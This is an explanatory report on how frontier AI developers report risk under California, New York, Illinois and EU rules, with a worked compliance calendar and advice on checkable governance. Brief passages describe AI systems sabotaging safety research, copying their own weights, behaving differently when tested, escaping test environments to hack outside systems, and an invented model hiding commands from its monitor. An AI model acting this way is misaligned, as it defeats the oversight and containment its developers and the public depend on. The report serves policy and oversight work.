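# Periodic Risk Reporting, Continuous Risk Analysis and External Evaluation at Frontier AI Developers

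## Background: who is asked to report, and why

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current technology. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require such companies to examine whether their models could contribute to severe harm, write down what they find, and disclose part of it to a public authority or to everyone. Several voluntary pledges add to these rules. Most of the rules and pledges also address whether anyone outside the company has checked the work.

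California and New York law define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises California's list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; crimes such as murder or extortion that an AI system commits on its own; and AI systems that evade the control of their developers or users. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to such harm, for example the ability to give expert help with a biological weapon.

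Both state laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outside these laws, "frontier model" means one of the most capable models of its time. The laws place heavier duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

### Why the developer has to do the reporting

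Developers are asked to report on the models they use internally because nobody else has the information. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors measure it. Outsiders have no such sources of information about a model that only the company's own staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators therefore cannot determine on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them. By contrast, US nuclear inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before the trials begin.

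This matters more because companies may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch in March 2023, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026). Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Some models may never be released. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

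Internal use, meaning any use inside the company of a model it has not released, also differs in kind from use by customers. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The company may let the model read proprietary code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. Delaney and colleagues see two sources of danger. A model may misbehave on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying out its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), or an employee with privileged access may misuse or steal the model. They expect both dangers to grow as AI takes over more of the research that leads to the next model, because a model needs wide access to do that work and does it faster than people can check. Companies may also hold such models back longer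 to avoid helping competitors, which would widen the gap between what exists and what the public knows about.

The reports have to come from the developer, which benefits if they are reassuring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest, because the same firm competes on capability and speed and also decides when its own system is too risky to release. Safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. The paper also gives two reasons for distrust that don't involve self-interest: close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, and developers cannot foresee every danger of what they build.

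It is hard to say how much this distorts the reports that companies publish. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and Axios notes that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The increase is evidence against the claim that a company always reports whatever suits it, but "low" is still a favorable rating for the company, and readers cannot see what a company left out.

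Outsiders have no product to sell, but most of them test models with the same access as an ordinary user. Making companies publish everything would not help, because attackers could use details of how a model could assist with a weapon or how a company guards its weights. Current rules and pledges mostly have the developer write the analysis, publish a redacted version, and show more of it to a regulator or an outside expert in confidence.

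### Four tasks on different clocks

"Reporting on risk" can refer to several quite different jobs, and a company that has done one of them may not have started on the next. Behind all of them stands the safety framework, a published document in which the developer sets out how it assesses and manages severe risks. (The state laws call it a frontier AI framework.)

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a transparency report, often as part of a longer document called a system card. Each of these documents covers one model at one point in time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, includes results from pre-release tests, such as tests of the model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons and to automate AI research.

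Developers publish risk reports on a regular schedule. In each report, the developer uses evidence to argue how large the risk from its models is at a given date. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it expected to publish one every three to six months. It explained that the analysis goes beyond the system cards, partly because it covers more than the properties of the models. California's law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

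The analysis can become outdated between two such dates. The February report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally before the end of that month, and wrote a separate risk analysis for it in April. To keep the threat analysis current, a developer has to notice when a new capability, a new use or an incident invalidates an assumption, and then redo the affected part without waiting for the next deadline. Much of this work is never made public.

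Letting outsiders test or audit is also a separate job, and it can happen at any point in the cycle. Brundage and colleagues propose deep checks at intervals for things that change slowly (such as governance), extra checks after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. They propose this because an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

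These distinctions matter for a model that never leaves the company. It has no release date, so the developer need never publish a release document for it, and the public will learn of it only through the periodic report, if at all. Incident reports have a separate deadline. The state laws list certain events as critical safety incidents, which a developer must report to the authorities within a fixed time of discovering them.

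### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing a company

An external evaluator is any person or body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence about risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability assessments as procedures for finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. In such an assessment, the evaluator gives the model tools and a task, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and scores the result. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5 to act autonomously and published its findings on the day of the model's release in August 2025.

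A model may score poorly in such a test because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator did too little elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. The model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it believes, correctly or not, that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than it would elsewhere. A test can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a dangerous capability is present than that it is absent.

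Reviewing a risk report resembles refereeing a scientific paper. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, and need not run the model. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with the automation of AI research. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about use of the model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such a verdict means that the report gives readers too little reason to believe the risk is low, not that the risk is high. The method is limited because a reviewer who works from the developer's material may never learn what is missing from it.

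An external auditor checks whether a company's controls and procedures exist and work as described. Suppose a developer states that only thirty employees can copy the weights of an unreleased model. Testing the model cannot verify that claim. An auditor would ask for the list of accounts, compare it with the access logs, interview the security staff and perhaps try to copy the weights from an account that should not have permission. Such audits are still new at AI companies. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). METR has also red-teamed Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, attacking them to find weaknesses, but this covers one control out of many.

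The literature uses these words more loosely. Brundage and colleagues define "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, "verification" as confirming a specific claim, and an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination that can draw on both. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published that report, a trial run, as *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an internal review and METR's. On the narrower usage, METR's work was a review rather than an audit, since it examined an argument about risk and did not inspect the company's controls. Anyone who reads that a developer "passed an audit" should therefore check what the outsiders examined.

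### Who does what

Inside the company, safety teams write the analysis and executives decide on release. The board of directors supervises the executives, so it is the only internal body that can overrule them. The board has so far played a modest part in risk reporting. The companies that made the White House pledge aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

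Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release. Both were called "AI Safety Institutes" until 2025, when governments were moving away from the language of safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the think tank CSIS, reports that CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by mid-2026. Neither body is a regulator, and both need a company's consent to access its unreleased models. Their tests have still found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

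METR is the most prominent non-profit evaluator, and Apollo Research is another. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free usage and access to their models. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but a company that finds an evaluator inconvenient may still deny it access to the next model.

Audit firms are the least developed part of the system. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, auditing of frontier developers, as they define it, did not yet exist. They want a largely private profession under public oversight, modeled on financial auditing, and they acknowledge that this model failed at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors drew most of their revenue from a few large clients. With only a handful of frontier developers, AI auditors could easily end up in the same position.

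Regulators receive the reports and enforce the duties. California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and summaries on internal use. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees developers of general-purpose models in the EU.

### From pledges to law

The first commitments were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, told the White House that they would test their models before release, with outside experts taking part, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. That October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws use the same threshold.

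Safety frameworks date from 2023, when METR introduced the idea and Anthropic published the first one in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing a framework and to assessing risks across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of these twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks contained some provision for accountability, but only eight named conditions under which the company would halt development, and seven committed the company to testing models in ways that bring out their full capabilities. No authority could penalise a company that wrote a weak framework or none.

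California's S.B. 1047, an early attempt at a binding law, would have placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and would have required a means of shutting models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. As late as April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from Apollo Research, stated that no governance of internal deployment existed.

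The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, California enacted a lighter law, S.B. 53, in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Both state laws explicitly mention internal use, but neither requires outside evaluation. California's legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York's dropped a similar duty amid fierce opposition, CSIS reports. Under both laws, developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so the main evidence about their models is still what they choose to report.

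## Finding out which reports are due, to whom and when

From January 2027, a developer that sells frontier models in the United States and the European Union will have to follow four sets of rules. California's S.B. 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act already binds developers of general-purpose models, who can sign a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply.

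The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. New York's legislature repealed the text of the RAISE Act that the governor had signed in December 2025 and replaced it with text modeled on California's law, so summaries of the act from 2025 are out of date. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers.

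The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
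|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Signatories with "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
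| Safety framework | Publish; review yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same | Same, from 2028 | Confirm at least two weeks before release; give to AI Office within five business days; reassess yearly |
| Report at release | Publish by the day of release | Same | Same; summaries must be machine-readable | Model Report to AI Office by release; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
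| Internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | No separate report |
| Incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
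| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, under the AI Act |
| Who sees it | Public: framework, release report. Office of Emergency Services: incidents, internal-use summaries | Public: same. Office in the Department of Financial Services: the rest | Public: same, plus redacted audit report. Emergency Management Agency: the rest; attorney general: incidents, audit report | AI Office: full documents. Public: summaries where necessary |
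| Outsiders required | No, but disclose how far they took part | Same as California | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Yes, independent tests of the model, with two exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

### What the state laws require in practice

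All three states require even small frontier developers to publish a basic release report, with items such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports, and to report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers are liable for the civil penalties, so a start-up that trains a model above the threshold and hides an incident breaks the law in all three states, but the attorney general cannot fine it under these provisions.

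The sums are also small for a large developer. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum revenue that makes a company count as large. The EU maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million.

The duty to report on internal use every three months is loosely defined. The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but none of the laws sets out how thorough the assessment must be or when the first three months begin. A developer can't skip the assessment, because its framework has to describe how it assesses and manages such risk, and breaking its own framework is a violation. It could still do a superficial one. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the confidential portal through which the state takes both these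 summaries and incident reports. Members of the public can use the portal too.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. Only one kind of incident requires no actual harm: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

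Most of the incidents that made news in 2026 probably fell outside this definition. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models reaching the internet from test environments and entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. Anthropic's assessment of its four cases found no attempt at concealment, and without deception or injury they do not meet the California definition. Developers may report such events voluntarily, and these companies made theirs public, but the state laws probably would have allowed them not to.

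In Illinois, only the framework and audit requirements start in 2028, although Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives that year as the effective date of the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the whistleblower rules and the disclosure statement start in January 2027. The act sets no later date for release reports, internal-use summaries or incident reports, so these also begin in 2027. During 2027, a large developer's release report in Illinois must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice the developer will use the framework it has published for California and New York.

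The disclosure statement is a registration form that lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contact persons, and contains no information about risk. A large developer must have a current one on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, and late filing costs $1,000 a day. Large developers must also share the cost of running each state's scheme. New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting duties by rule, so developers may have more reports to file there after January.

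### What the EU Code adds

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act still requires a developer that does not sign it to test its systemic-risk models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and show the Commission by other means that it does so. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Signatories write a Model Report for each model, which explains why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a material change in the model's capabilities. If they are about to release such a change themselves, they must finish the update first. They must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months. They can skip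 this update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed.

The state laws have no equivalent. In California, a developer does not have to update a model's release report until it releases a substantially modified version, even if outsiders learn more about the model in the meantime.

The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. The first is if the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already gone through the Code's process. The second is if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the additional uncertainty in its risk assessment. The second exception could matter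 a good deal because few organisations do this work.

Incident deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model exfiltrating its own weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Theft of model weights can be reportable to the AI Office but not under California law.

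### Does the threshold still catch frontier models?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high.

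If Anthropic counts operations as the state laws do, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under those laws. In that case, the company does not legally have to issue release reports for them, cover them in its internal-use summaries, or report incidents that involve only them. California and Illinois still encourage developers to report such incidents.

Anthropic itself is probably still a frontier developer. California and New York apply that term to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold, so one such model is enough, and "most" implies that Anthropic has at least one. It must therefore keep a published framework, but the framework has to apply only to its models above the threshold. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", so a company might argue that it is no longer a frontier developer once it stops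 training models of that size.

Under the laws, a model's operation count includes the original training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A base model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, followed by 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, totals 1.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the threshold. The definition doesn't specify whether to include the computing used to generate training data with another model, which can be considerable. Two companies could therefore count the same work differently without outsiders knowing.

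Anthropic still publishes system cards and risk reports for models that may fall below the state laws' threshold, so readers have lost little so far. But the company could now stop publishing them for those models without breaking the laws. A less forthcoming developer could reach the same capabilities with the same amount of computing and publish nothing.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so its rules still cover models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which may include many of those Kaplan describes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

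California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether the definitions still fit, and to recommend changes. Among other things, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold set in computing operations gives companies advance notice, since they plan their training runs, but it is hard for outsiders to verify if, as Kaplan writes, the public estimates were wrong. A threshold based on measured capabilities would not give that notice, because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. Any change the department recommends would take effect only if the legislature amended the law.

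### Why only Illinois kept the outside audit

The legislative findings in the California and New York acts suggest why lawmakers settled for disclosure after they dropped mandatory outside evaluation. Both describe the problem as reporting that is not consistent or sufficient across developers, and state the intent "to create more transparency". If that is the problem, requiring developers to publish is an adequate remedy. The veto of S.B. 1047 a year earlier probably also made California's sponsors more willing to drop contested parts.

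Illinois's audit requirements drew opposition too. Gadget Review quotes Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, calling them "all liability and no standards". Developers also worried about showing outsiders their trade secrets and security arrangements.

The argument for an annual audit is that it gives someone outside a developer the job of checking whether it follows its own framework, which the other two laws don't do. A developer in California must follow its framework and can be fined if it doesn't, but the attorney general would have to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a leak or the company's own documents.

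Illinois lawmakers kept the duty but amended the bill to meet many of the objections. They specified the auditor's qualifications and the contents of the audit, let developers insist on measures such as on-site review and limits on note-taking, postponed the audit to 2028, and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, according to Gadget Review. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that it passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. It also helped that the companies already had to write frameworks for California, so Illinois was adding a check on existing documents.

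The complaint about standards still applies, because the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and no such body of standards exists yet for the safety of frontier models. The auditor can measure compliance against the requirements of the act and the developer's own framework. That makes an audit feasible, but it also makes passing easier for a company with a vague framework than for one with a precise framework.

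The auditor examines whether the developer complied and how good its internal controls are, but nobody has to test a model. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. The law requires the developer to retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, but sets no date by which the first auditor must finish.

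The effect will extend beyond Illinois because the large developers operate nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. From 2028, a company audited for Illinois will have a published audit report that Californians can also read.

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

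- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

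The accord contained no dates, but the White House announced them on 3 December. According to Stan, each company has now promised to hire the external auditor, form the internal team, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Each has also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, the target date for the board committee's review.

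On paper, the accord goes further than California or New York because it includes an outside check, and its deadline for hiring an auditor comes a year before the Illinois audit duty. It also sets no threshold for training operations, so a signatory cannot exempt a model because it took only 9 × 10^25 operations to train. But companies don't have to publish what their auditors find, the accord doesn't define auditor independence, and there is no penalty for missing a date. President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) interprets the accord's terms in much the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

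The administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October. It has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A developer should treat this request as a separate channel, since a report to the task force does not fulfill the duty to report to a state.

The FRONTIER Act, which would among other things license outside evaluators, is still pending in Congress, so no developer has a deadline under it. If Congress passes such a law, its effect on the state duties will depend on its wording. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also allow developers to meet their incident-reporting duties by complying with equivalent federal rules, once the state agency has designated those rules. New York would still require copies of the federal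 reports, and Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it includes independent audits.

### A worked calendar

Tarn AI is an invented company with 2026 revenue of $2 billion and offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. On 1 November 2026 it begins training its first frontier model, planned at 3 × 10^26 operations, and publishes its framework the same day. It has signed the EU Code and intends to sell the model in Europe.

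Tarn's staff start using the model on 1 February 2027. On 10 March the company discovers that the model hid commands from the monitoring system and copied its own weights to an outside server. Nobody is hurt, but Tarn concludes that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which makes this a critical safety incident in all three states. Tarn resolves the incident on 1 April, amends its framework the same day and releases the model on 15 April.

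| Date | What is due | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | Notice that the model will exceed 10^25 operations | European Commission |
| 13 December 2026 | Confirmed EU framework, if notice went out on the last day; copy within five business days, by 18 December | AI Office |
| 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements on file; framework must also meet New York's law | New York and Illinois regulators |
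| 11 March | Incident disclosure, only if death or serious injury is imminent | Police or public safety agency |
| 13 March | Incident report (72 hours) | New York regulator; Illinois agency and attorney general |
| 15 March | First report on the copied weights (five days) | AI Office |
| 25 March | Incident report (15 days) | California Office of Emergency Services |
| 15 April | Release report, with summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' involvement | Public |
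| 15 April | Model Report | AI Office |
| 1 May | Amended framework, with reasons (30 days) | Public |
| 1 May | First summary on internal use, then 1 August, 1 November and so on | California, New York and Illinois regulators |
| 31 May | Final incident report (60 days after resolution) | AI Office |
| 15 October | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | AI Office |
| 1 November | Yearly review of the framework | Internal; changes go to the public |
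| 1 January 2028 | Illinois framework and audit duties begin; Illinois disclosure statement due for renewal | Illinois regulator; public |
| 15 April 2028 | Yearly reassessment of the EU framework | Internal; updates go to the AI Office |
| 1 January 2029 | Renewal of disclosure statement | New York regulator |

The laws don't say when the three months for internal-use summaries begin, so Tarn has assumed they start on the first day of internal use. A company that already sends summaries for older models would include the new model in its next regular summary, which could be due much sooner. The renewal dates are based on the assumptions that Tarn filed its disclosure statements on 1 January 2027 and that nothing material in them has changed since.

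Tarn's lawyers should also check the date of discovery carefully. California's 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident, but the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can start earlier, as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an engineer saw the suspicious logs on 8 March and they were clear enough to support that belief, the 72-hour deadline was 11 March, only a day after Tarn thought the period had started. Weekends count too, so even a 10 March start gives a deadline of Saturday, 13 March 2027. The simplest solution is to draft one report that gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, and to send it to all three states within 72 hours of the first credible sign of an incident.

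Nothing new is due on 1 February. Tarn's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively internally, and Tarn must follow that framework, but no regulator receives notice that internal use has begun. California could first learn of this model from the incident report on 25 March.

The public could learn even less. The release report does not have to cover incidents, and the reports to the states are exempt from public records laws. Tarn has to explain publicly why it amended its framework, which might hint at the incident. Otherwise the incident may appear only as an anonymous entry in the yearly totals that California and New York will publish at the beginning of 2028.

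### Enforcement so far

There has been very little enforcement. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's has applied for eleven months, but the attorney general, who alone can sue under it, does not appear to have done so. Companies may be complying, or their violations may have gone undetected. Outsiders will have little evidence either way until Cal OES publishes its first anonymised summary of incidents, due from 1 January 2027.

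Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

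The AI Act's exemption for testing could decide these cases. It covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it covers the incidents. However, it excludes testing in real-world conditions. The companies believed they were running contained tests, but the models broke into real systems. If the Commission loses this argument, the EU rules will barely constrain a model in the months before its release, when the state laws require only a confidential quarterly summary and a report of any serious incident.

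## Describing internal governance so that it can be checked

Hardly anyone outside a company can stop it from training or using a model before release, so a great deal depends on how the company makes its own decisions. The developer describes this in its safety framework. The description is useful if someone with access to the company's records could use it to catch the company breaking its own rules. It should tell the reader:

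- which post is responsible for each risk, such as help with biological weapons or theft of model weights;
- who can stop a training run or a release, and who can overrule that person;
- who checks that these people follow the procedure, and whom the checker reports to;
- what information reaches the board, how often, and who prepares it;
- how staff can raise a concern without going through their own manager.

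The public can't inspect the records, so it depends on auditors, regulators and employees, who need a precise statement to check the records against.

### What the laws require

The state laws require very little of this. The California Legislature listed ten matters that a framework must describe, and the item on governance reads in full: "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." The item doesn't mention a board, a responsible officer or a power of veto.

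Six other items touch on governance. The framework must describe how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- decides when to update the framework;
- secures the weights of unreleased models;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

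The remaining three items concern standards, capability thresholds and safeguards.

The New York State Senate kept the list but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each item, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. A one-line answer that satisfies California's law might therefore not satisfy New York's, though nobody can test this before the New York law takes effect in January.

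Illinois uses California's wording, but the outside audit it requires from 2028 must also cover whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its duties. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects auditors to ask whether these staff have enough authority and resources. The firm suggests that developers appoint a chief AI safety officer, have a board committee oversee catastrophic risk, and write down how staff should escalate an incident.

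The EU Code is more specific about the board. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

California's rules on staff concerns are much more detailed than its rules on governance. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a danger or a violation, and must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a report. This is the only information the act requires a company to give its directors. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it,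 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while training a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators dropped protection for contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois also requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

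### Vague and checkable sentences

The table shows how Tarn AI, the invented company from the previous section, might cover three of the ten items.

| Item | Vague | Checkable | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release or extensive internal use | "Senior leadership considers safety results before major deployments." | "We will not release a model, or let more than 50 employees use it, until the chief risk officer signs a written risk assessment. Only the chief executive can overrule a refusal, and must send the board written reasons within two days." | Signed assessments, access logs, letters to the board |
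| Response to incidents | "We have robust processes for handling incidents." | "The engineer on call can shut down any model without asking for approval. Within 24 hours of an alert, the head of security decides whether we must report it and records the reasons." | Duty roster, shutdown records, decision log |
| Internal governance | "The board maintains appropriate oversight of catastrophic risk." | "The head of internal audit reports to the board's risk committee every quarter, without executives present. Only the committee can dismiss the head of internal audit." | Committee minutes, employment contract |

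The sentences that can be checked name a role and a deadline or limit, and following them leaves records. Records showing that 80 employees had access to a model on 3 May and that the chief risk officer signed on 10 May would prove that Tarn broke its framework. A promise that leadership will "consider" the results can't be checked this way, because no records could prove that leadership failed to do so.

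Tarn's lawyers might still prefer the vague versions, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, and every precise promise creates another way to break the law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most of the twelve frameworks they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who has the final say. They accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled. That is a reasonable defense of a loosely worded capability threshold, but a poor one for not saying who signs the release, because the company already knows that.

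### How internal audit would work

Safety staff know the most about a company's safeguards, but they can't credibly check their own work. Banks and listed companies solve this with internal audit, a department that reports directly to the board and examines how the company manages its risks. The internal teams promised in the White House accord would do similar work.

Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer could set up an internal audit department. A chief audit executive would run it and report to the board or its audit committee. The auditors would work separately from the product and safety teams and have no incentives tied to developing or releasing models. Many qualified candidates will come from the safety team, so new auditors should have to wait before auditing controls they recently helped design.

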